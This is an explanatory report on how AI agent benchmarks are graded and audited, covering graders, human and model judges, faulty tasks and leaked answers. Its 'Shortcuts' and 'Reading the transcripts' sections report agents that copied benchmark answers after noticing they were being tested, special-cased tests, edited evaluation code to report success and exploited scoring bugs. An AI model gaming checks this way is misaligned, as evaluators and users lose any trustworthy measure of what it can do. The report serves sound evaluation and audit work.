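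Each task starts from a project that an expert has already completed. An engineer turns it into a runnable task and tries it out. A committee then checks that the expert's reference output is correct and that the grader's limits are neither impossibly narrow nor too generous. During a run, the agent reads from an input folder and writes to an output folder, but cannot access the reference output. The grader compares the agent's output with the reference only after the agent has stopped. The download page, Berkeley RDI's *Agents Last Exam*, offers the input files openly but releases the reference outputs only to people the university's research centre has approved.

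Most of the graders apply a pass-or-fail condition before they measure quality. For the milling tasks, software simulates the agent's instructions, and any collision sets the score to zero. If there is none, the grader samples 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part and measures how far each lies from the reference part:

score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

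A part with 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and all of them within 2.0 mm scores 0.86. The condition makes sense here, because a part that looks right is useless if the instructions would wreck the machine. But this kind of condition can also hide partial progress. On a task to transcribe orchestral music, Claude Opus 4.7 exported a music file but not the required printable score or screenshot, so it scored zero before the grader compared any notes.

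Code grades 93.2% of the public workflows. A model judges the other 6.8%, mostly images and video, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions about details such as visible seams in a texture. If the only proposed grader for a task is a model asked whether the result looks correct, Sun and colleagues either drop the task or redesign it to produce something a program can check. Anyone with the saved files can therefore repeat most of the grading exactly, even after the judge models have changed. The rule also makes the sample less likely to include legal or design tasks whose quality only an experienced person can judge, so the scores describe performance on the checkable part of each profession.

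The best agent in the paper, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, earned full credit on 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest tier and none of the 38 tasks in the hardest. The same pairing scores 82% on Terminal-Bench. Sun and colleagues used models to classify the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, leaving out runs that hit a time or resource limit. The agent chose a wrong strategy or gave up early in 47% of these failures and lacked knowledge or made up data in 31%. The remaining 22% were mistakes in carrying out a sound plan.

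Later results can be misread because the benchmark has two main measures. The pass rate is the share of tasks completed, while the score is an average that includes partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page from September 2026, lists 59.3% for Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. These are average scores. In July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) had reported the same 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a pass rate of 30.6%. An archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, lists Astra's score as 59.3% and its pass rate as 34.2%. Astra's pass rate is about ten points above the best in the paper, 24.0%, and its average score is 13.5 points above the paper's best, 45.8%. Comparing OpenAI's 59.3% with the paper's 24.0% would mix the two measures and wrongly suggest that performance had more than doubled in about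 three months.

The benchmark's builders have since replaced the public tasks with a new set of 122. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a pass rate of 45.9%, according to *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a page by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark.

| Agent (model in scaffold) | Reported | Public tasks | Pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | June 2026 | 152 | 23.0% | 45.8% |
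| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | July 2026 | 152 | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | September 2026 | 147 | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | November 2026 | 122 (v1.1) | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | November 2026 | 122 (v1.1) | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw | November 2026 | 122 (v1.1) | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Astra's pass rate is more than eight points higher on the new set than on the old one, so scores from the two versions should not be plotted as one trend. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the new set, Claude Opus 5.5 completed slightly more tasks than Astra but had a lower average score.

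### A grader for the invoice

The invoice task needs a mixture of these checks. The harness saves the ledger, purchase orders, supplier records, payments and mailbox before the run and again afterwards. Assume that the company's accountants accept a mistaken entry if the agent has fully reversed it. A run passes only if all five checks do:

1. **Debt.** The open debt for the delivery is exactly 1,840 euros, all of it under invoice 3382.
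2. **Filing.** The scan is on file as invoice 3398, with a link that marks it as a duplicate of invoice 3382.
3. **Email.** The outbox contains a message to the supplier's address on record that names both invoice numbers.
4. **Meaning.** A judge model answers yes to one question: do the agent's messages, taken together, tell the supplier that the company will pay only once for this delivery?
5. **Unwanted changes.** Nothing else differs between the two saved copies, apart from read marks, timestamps, log entries and a mistaken entry together with its full reversal.

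An agent that does nothing passes the first and last checks and fails the other three. The agent that recorded a second debt of 1,840 euros and promised to pay both invoices fails the checks on the debt, the filing, the meaning of its email and unwanted changes to the ledger. The agent that misread the crooked total but found the earlier invoice passes every check, despite its clumsy sentences. If an agent did the task correctly but also replaced the supplier's bank details with those from a fraudulent email, it would fail only the fifth check.

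## Judging finished work that a program cannot check

Suppose the company in the invoice example also asks its agent for a five-page report on which air filter supplier to keep. A program can confirm that the file opens and that the spending totals match the ledger. It can't check whether the recommendation follows from the figures, or whether the purchasing manager could act on it. A person, or a model standing in for one, has to judge that. The judge can mark the report against a rubric, compare it blind with a report that a professional wrote from the same files, or decide, as the report's user, whether to accept it. Each method yields a percentage that means something different.

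### Rubrics, comparisons and acceptance

Each item in a rubric should be a question a marker can settle separately, such as whether the report compares delivery times for every supplier. Someone who knows the work writes the items, and an expert or a model marks them. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, recruited more than 20 open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, for its FrontierCode benchmark of June 2026. According to AI Beat (2026), each maintainer spent over 40 hours building tasks, and every task has a rubric written by a maintainer of the project it came from.

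A rubric score can be an average with partial credit or the share of deliverables that meet every required item, as with the two measures in *Agents' Last Exam*. A report that lacks only its recommendation may score 90% with partial credit, even though it gives the manager nothing to act on.

To measure disagreement, two people mark the same deliverables separately and the evaluator counts how often they match. Raw agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two markers who each pass a random 90% of items will agree on 82% of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

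kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when the markers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree.

In a blind comparison, an expert in the same occupation sees the request and two unlabelled deliverables, one from the agent and one from a professional. The expert picks the better one or calls a tie. Evaluators then report the agent's win rate or its win-or-tie rate. An agent as good as the professionals would win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties. Winning doesn't prove that the agent's deliverable is usable, because the professional's might be poor, and a deliverable that loses may still be useful. Evaluators measure disagreement between experts by giving the same pair to several of them.

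Acceptance is the measure closest to a completion rate. It is the percentage of deliverables that a judge would accept as finished. The judge is the client, manager or maintainer who would have to use the work, or someone told to take that person's place. Hong applied a threshold of this kind, the employee standard, to Epoch's own tasks. Acceptance depends heavily on how strict the judge is, which an evaluator can measure by including work already known to be good enough, without telling the judge.

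### Code that passes its tests and fails review

In software, a program and a person can judge the same code change, so their verdicts can be compared directly. In August 2025, METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. METR's *Research Update* reports that the agent passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's proposed code changes against a five-item rubric and found that none could have been merged as it stood.

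| Fault | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed them (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

Every patch had at least three of the five faults. Apart from wrong core function, which the tests are meant to catch, the faults were about as common in patches that passed as in patches that failed, though four passing patches are too few to be sure. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours the maintainers had needed for an average issue, so the agent had saved work without completing the task. METR also notes that both projects are mature and have unusually high standards for documentation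 and testing, so a less demanding project might have accepted more of the patches.

METR's staff would not have had to maintain the code themselves. For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR therefore hired four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, mixed with 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

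That 68% measures the judges, so METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by it. An agent whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore scores 50%. On this adjusted scale, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the automated tests (35 points without the adjustment), and about half of the test-passing patches would not have been merged.

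The maintainers' objections went beyond finishing touches. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to a mergeable change, including many they had rejected. When METR counted any patch that reached that mark as a pass, the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores. The maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the reported problem.

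These studies do not show that agents cannot produce mergeable work. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer's comments, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The size of the gap may well be different for current models, since the newest model in the larger study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the mix of faults was already changing. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, acceptance barely rose, but many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

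### GDPval: comparison with a professional

Most office work, unlike code, has no tests to compare with people's verdicts, so OpenAI's researchers relied on blind comparison in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and takes an expert about seven hours on average.

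For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables, spending over an hour on each comparison. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per model on each task. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

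At publication in October 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose deliverables won or tied 47.6% of the time. Models are now several generations newer, so the figure is useful mainly as an example of how to read a comparison. A deliverable can lose and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had another group of experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. These experts considered about 29% of them bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. For 23%, they preferred the model's work to the professional's. Most of the rest, a little under half of the sample, were acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

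A win rate says little about time saved until somebody adds the cost of checking. If a person tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the job whenever it falls short, the expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × the person's own time

On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to complete one of the public tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced a deliverable 90 times as fast as the expert and won 39% of the time. With review and rework included, using it made the job only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have finished sooner working alone. The calculation assumes that the expert redoes the whole task after every loss, which overstates the rework because many losing deliverables were acceptable.

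Because expert grading is slow, Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. They scored each verdict as 1 if it favored the model, 0 if it favored the professional and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two scores. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on average, and the grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. Two judges choosing among the three verdicts at random would score about 56%, so the grader's margin over chance is roughly two-thirds of the experts' margin.

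The automated grader agreed less with experts when judging the stronger OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access or being unable to make out sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts to grade the work.

### The Remote Labor Index

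In the same month as GDPval, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which the best agent scored 2.5%. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them through the freelance platform Upwork. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

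The two benchmarks use similar thresholds, since both count work that is at least as good as a professional's. They differ most in the type of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas the index includes animation, architecture, product design, audio production and games. A typical project is to produce a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic renders of a new bathroom from a scanned plan, site photos and measurements.

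Mazeika and colleagues first tried writing a detailed rubric for each project. The rubrics often failed to capture whether the project was complete, because a deliverable could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They switched to a single overall judgement. A trained evaluator studies the brief, the files and the freelancer's deliverable, and then puts the agent's work in one of three classes:

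1. It satisfies the brief less well or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is better overall.

Three people judge each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that the majority places in the second or third class. Each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average.

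The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Raw agreement will be stronger evidence of reliable judging once agents succeed more often, since chance agreement is only 52% at an acceptance rate of 40%. Mazeika and colleagues also checked every deliverable that the judges had marked as a success, which guards against false passes. When people compared two agents' deliverables, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

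Early failures were often basic. Across about 400 evaluations, 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% contained corrupted files, and some had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and interactive charts.

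The automation rate has risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice that of Opus 4.8. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) quotes newer scores from Anthropic's November launch of Claude Fable 5.2.

| Agent's model | Published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
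| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the rise up to July. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, agents originally had a budget of $30 per project. By July the Center for AI Safety was allowing $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also gave agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each deliverable until it approved the work or the money ran out. The scores also rest on few successes. On 240 projects, 2.5% is six projects and 15.8% is 38, and sampling error alone puts the second figure between about 12% and 21%. An earlier figure of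 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, as a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains. Counting the missing 22 as failures would have given 14.6%.

The Center for AI Safety declined to calculate a time horizon from the index because success stays flat or rises slightly as projects take people longer. The models tested in July still cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours. On GDPval, in contrast, win rates were highest for tasks of under two hours and declined steadily after that. The most likely reason for the difference is that longer tasks tend to be harder within one kind of work, but not across a benchmark that mixes music, architecture and code.

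An automation rate of 41.3% also does not mean agents can do 41.3% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for a result, and the final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both the index and GDPval are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that an agent could take over a whole profession.

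### The automated judge that passed too much

Having three people judge every deliverable is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an automated judge, itself a frontier agent. The judge opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the agent's work was acceptable. The researchers calibrated it on four older systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, by adjusting one threshold until its overall acceptance rate matched the human judges' 3.3%. They then applied it to two models not used in the calibration.

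| Model | People's rate | Automated judge's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. But its acceptance rates were two to three times too high. For GPT-5.5, the percentages correspond to the judge accepting 43 of 240 projects and people accepting 15. People therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43 projects the judge accepted, or about two in three.

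The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open the project in the right professional software, use it competently and notice what a client would notice, and agents are still weak at all of this. For example, GPT-5.5 produced a bathroom design with a good-looking render, but it had made the render with an image generator, and the 3D model the render was supposed to depict was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge that looked only at the render would miss these flaws, which anyone who opened the 3D file could see.

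Zheng and colleagues found high agreement between GPT-4 and people on chat answers, but that is a poor guide to how well a model can judge finished work. The judge can read a chat answer in full, while the faults in a 3D project may be several menus deep in a program that the judge can barely use.

Calibration could not have prevented the error. Matching an overall rate of 3.3% shows only that false passes and false fails balanced out on the older systems. A new model whose work is more polished but still defective adds false passes with nothing to offset them. The new set-up may have made this worse, because an agent that revises its work until it passes a critic model's review will tend to produce work that passes review by models.

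### When a model's verdict is enough

A model judge can be good enough for ranking agents that are far apart, or for checking whether a change to an agent's scaffold made it better or worse. In both cases the judge's errors largely cancel out, provided it makes the same kinds of errors on both sides. That condition fails when the judge comes from the same model family as one of the agents, as GDPval's grader did. Using a model judge is also risky when the agents are close. People accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's, but the automated judge rated the two almost equally.

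Tracking progress over a longer period is hard because the automated judge's errors change with the models it judges. The index's judge would have shown acceptance rising more than fivefold between the older systems and GPT-5.5, when people saw it roughly double.

An absolute rate needs people, though they don't have to grade everything. If a is the share of deliverables that the automated judge passes, v the share of those passes that people would accept, and w the share of its fails that people would accept, then

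corrected rate = a × v + (1 − a) × w

The evaluator gets a by running the judge on everything, and estimates v and w by having people review a random sample of its passes and another of its fails. METR's study of SWE-bench patches took a similar approach, with the test suite as the automated judge. Maintainers reviewed every patch that passed, and METR at first assumed that they would have rejected all the others, which sets w to zero. It then had them review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue, or 3.7%. If 60% of patches pass the tests, a w of 3.7% raises the corrected rate by 1.5 points, and METR's results hardly changed.

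Suppose an automated judge passes 200 of 1,000 supplier reports, or 20%. Purchasing managers grade 50 of the passes and accept 20, then grade 50 of the fails and accept one. The corrected pass rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 9.6%, less than half the judge's 20%. The margin of error is about plus or minus 4 points. More than half of that uncertainty comes from the fails, even though the managers accepted only one of them, because each graded fail represents 16 reports, compared with four for each graded pass.

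The judge in this example is worth running even though it is wrong about most of the reports it passes. If the managers had ignored it and graded 100 reports drawn at random from the whole set, the margin of error would have been nearly 6 points, and they would have needed almost 200 reports to reduce it to 4.

The managers should grade without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include some reports by professionals, so that the evaluator can tell a weak agent from a strict manager. Each new model needs a fresh sample, since v and w are specific to each pairing of judge and agent. Grading 100 deliverables with three people each would take about 57 hours of work at the pace of the Remote Labor Index, and more than 300 at GDPval's.

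## Faulty tasks and false passes

Programs grade far more cheaply than people do, but a mistake in a task or its grader recurs on every run, so repeating the test doesn't average it out. An evaluator should therefore check whether an agent can pass each task without doing the work, in which case the score may include false passes, and whether an agent can do the work and still fail, in which case the score may include false fails.

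τ-bench and its successor have had both faults. In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database as it was. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that sends only empty replies passes these tasks too.

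*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-use tests, gives an example of a false fail from τ²-bench. A customer asked the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It also left the database in the correct state. The grader failed the run because it searched the reply for 1,628, a total that included the reservations the customer wanted to cancel.

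### An audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues drew on 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults to write a three-part checklist. The first part covers the task and its environment, including whether the harness clears away the previous run, whether the agent can access the ground truth and whether a reference solution passes. The second covers the grader. For example, a grader that compares end states should accept every state a successful agent could reach and also check records the task did not involve. The third covers what the benchmark's builders publish, such as known flaws, statistical uncertainty and the scores of simple baselines.

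They then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven had flawed tasks or environments, seven had flawed grading, and all ten fell short on reporting.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance coding) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| τ-bench, airline | An unchanged database passes every task that calls for a refusal | An idle agent scores 38% |
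| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and accepts an empty reply on some tasks | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could get by exploiting the fault, and isn't evidence that any tested agent did so. The KernelBench figure measures real inflation, because it comes from re-examining code that an AI system had produced. OSWorld's fault developed over time, as the live sites changed and no longer had the page elements its graders looked for. Frozen copies of websites, like those in REAL, don't have this problem.

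### How doing nothing scores 38%

In τ-bench, an agent that does nothing passes any task where the right response is a refusal, because the database should stay unchanged and the grader doesn't require a particular message. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set, so the idle agent scored higher on the airline set than an agent built on GPT-4o, which completed 35% of the tasks. An agent that copied the whole database into its reply would have scored 40%, because on another 2% of airline tasks the grader only checks that the reply contains a certain piece of database text.

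The free marks also make good scores hard to interpret. Since 38% of the airline tasks require no change, an agent that scores 60% on the set may have passed only about 35% of the tasks that do require one, or (60 − 38) / 62. On the tasks that require no change, it may have refused properly or got stuck, and the grader passes it in both cases.

Refusal tasks are worth keeping because a company needs an agent that can say no, but they should require something an idle agent cannot produce, such as a reply that gives the customer the correct reason. The evaluator can also, at almost no expense, run an idle agent on every task and publish its score beside the others.

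The fault persisted after it was discovered. In November 2026, *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating graders, identified 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench on which the check cannot distinguish a correct run from doing nothing. Coding benchmarks are less prone to this fault. SWE-bench includes tests that fail on the unchanged program, so an idle agent should never pass. *Veritas* confirmed this on 138 of the 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined, while the verdicts on the other two changed between repeats.

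The same paper also reports less reassuring results from running reference solutions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on ten more, and one environment would not build. The paper attributes these failures to its own set-up, not the tasks. An evaluator who borrows a benchmark should therefore run the reference solutions on their own machines first, or failures caused by the set-up will count against the agent.

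### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed τ-bench's airline and retail tasks by hand and found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one task, the answer key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer didn't want to do, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Another task's key accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free checked bags, although both satisfied the request.

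Many requests were also ambiguous. For example, customers asked to pay with "the credit card" when they had two on file, and the grader accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They corrected the keys, clarified the requests and tested three models on the original and revised airline tasks, averaging three runs.

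| Model | Original tasks | Repaired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The original differences were small enough to be noise on 50 tasks, and clearer requests would have made the work easier for any agent. Still, the unequal gains suggest that a wrong answer key lowers a good agent's score more than a weak agent's, because the weak agent would often have failed the task anyway.

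Repairing a faulty task can create false passes. Under the corrected answer key for the delayed flight, the agent looks up the customer's details and sends no certificate, so the database should not change. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it now passes unless the grader also checks the reply.

Others have since adopted or repeated these repairs. Princeton HAL warns on its *Benchmark* page for the original airline set that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, and it computes its main results from a cleaned set. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, found that invalid tasks had capped strong models' scores and that a separate scoring fault had inflated some models' scores.

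### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. By February 2026 the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: tests that reject correct work, and models whose training data included the answers.

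At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details that the problem description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the description didn't give, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

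The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit didn't cover problems outside that hard group. METR's maintainers had found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of the 27 issues they checked. The figures are compatible because faulty tasks account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. If an agent fails all 82 flawed problems, they make up about 27% of its failures when it scores 40%, and 82% when it scores 80%. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement.

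To test for leaked answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

Narrow tests make such memories more valuable. The tests for one problem require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally good programmer without that memory would probably have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

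Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect patches. These false passes, together with similar errors on a smaller version of SWE-bench, caused many leaderboard entries to be ranked incorrectly.

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's leak test had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

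Testing on newer material is another way to look for leaked knowledge. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a video game almost ten years old, and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the old game and 35% in the new one. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that relied only on memory would have done badly at the newer game.

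### Who checks the benchmarks

Epoch AI began publishing reviews of other people's benchmarks in October 2026. In a batch announced on 23 October, it rated one benchmark Verified and three Flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four. Eight benchmarks are too few to support strong conclusions about the field as a whole.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset if one exists. The second score is especially useful to a buyer because if two agents swap places on the cleaner tasks, as GPT-5 and the other models did on τ-bench, the original ranking is a poor basis for choosing between them.

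### Shortcuts

Even when the answer key is correct, an agent may reach the right answer in a way the designers didn't intend. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from hundreds of transcripts and from reports by safety organisations. Web agents that were supposed to research a question found the benchmark's dataset, remarked in their reasoning that it was a test for AI systems, and copied the answers. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, agents found online write-ups with the exact solutions. Some agents on SWE-bench could read a later version of the project that already contained the bug fix.

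Other agents special-case the tests by writing code that returns the expected results without computing them. One agent that was supposed to reproduce a scientific figure read text files instead of running the scripts. Agents have also changed the evaluation code to report success or exploited bugs in the scoring. The invoice task could have a similar flaw. If the harness left the expected ledger in a folder the agent could open, the agent could copy it without recognizing that the scan was a duplicate.

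Most published examples of these problems come without an estimate of how often they occur. Evaluators can sometimes measure a shortcut's effect by closing it and testing again, as Zhu and colleagues did on CVE-Bench, where agents try to exploit real-world security flaws in web applications. Closing an unintended network route lowered success rates by 10%. One grader also counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. This error had inflated performance by 32.5%.

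Newer models still find new shortcuts. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch's board-game benchmark. A surprisingly high score can be a sign of a faulty test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench before a developer traced the result to an apparent fault in the test environment.

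Finding an unexpected route to an answer can be a skill, and an employee who finds a published answer to a client's question has done nothing wrong. But a benchmark score is useful only if it predicts success on other work, and an agent that passes by finding the answer key online hasn't shown that it can solve a client's problem that has no published answer.

### Reading the transcripts

A grader that checks only the outcome will miss most shortcuts, so a reviewer has to examine what the agent did. Kirgis and colleagues call this log analysis. The reviewer first decides what to look for and checks that the transcripts are complete, including the agent's full instructions, which determine whether a shortcut was forbidden. The reviewer then writes a rubric for recognising the behaviour and compares its labels with human judgements on transcripts that weren't used to write it. Finally, the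 reviewer compares the labels with the outcomes, because shortcuts that appear only in failed runs haven't inflated the score.

The purpose determines which errors matter most. Somebody looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, should miss as few real cases as possible but can tolerate false alarms, because a person can quickly check each one. Somebody estimating how often something happens needs to keep both kinds of error small. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) demonstrates a quality check on Cybench's 40 challenges. To judge whether the evaluation had worked as intended, the reviewers first had to understand the whole set-up, including the agents' tools and what the agents knew about the test.

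Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-bench's airline tasks, using runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, because either pattern suggests a faulty task. Two models then judged from the prompts, transcripts and answer keys whether each result deserved to pass, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researchers also checked every task themselves.

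They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight ambiguous requests, and eight database or grading errors. They learned only afterwards that Cuadron and colleagues had already audited the same tasks. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 (kappa 0.64), so careful people can disagree about whether a task is faulty.

The model judges flagged nearly all the faulty tasks but also many sound ones. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers considered faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Models can therefore narrow down which tasks people need to read, but removing every task they flag would also discard sound ones.

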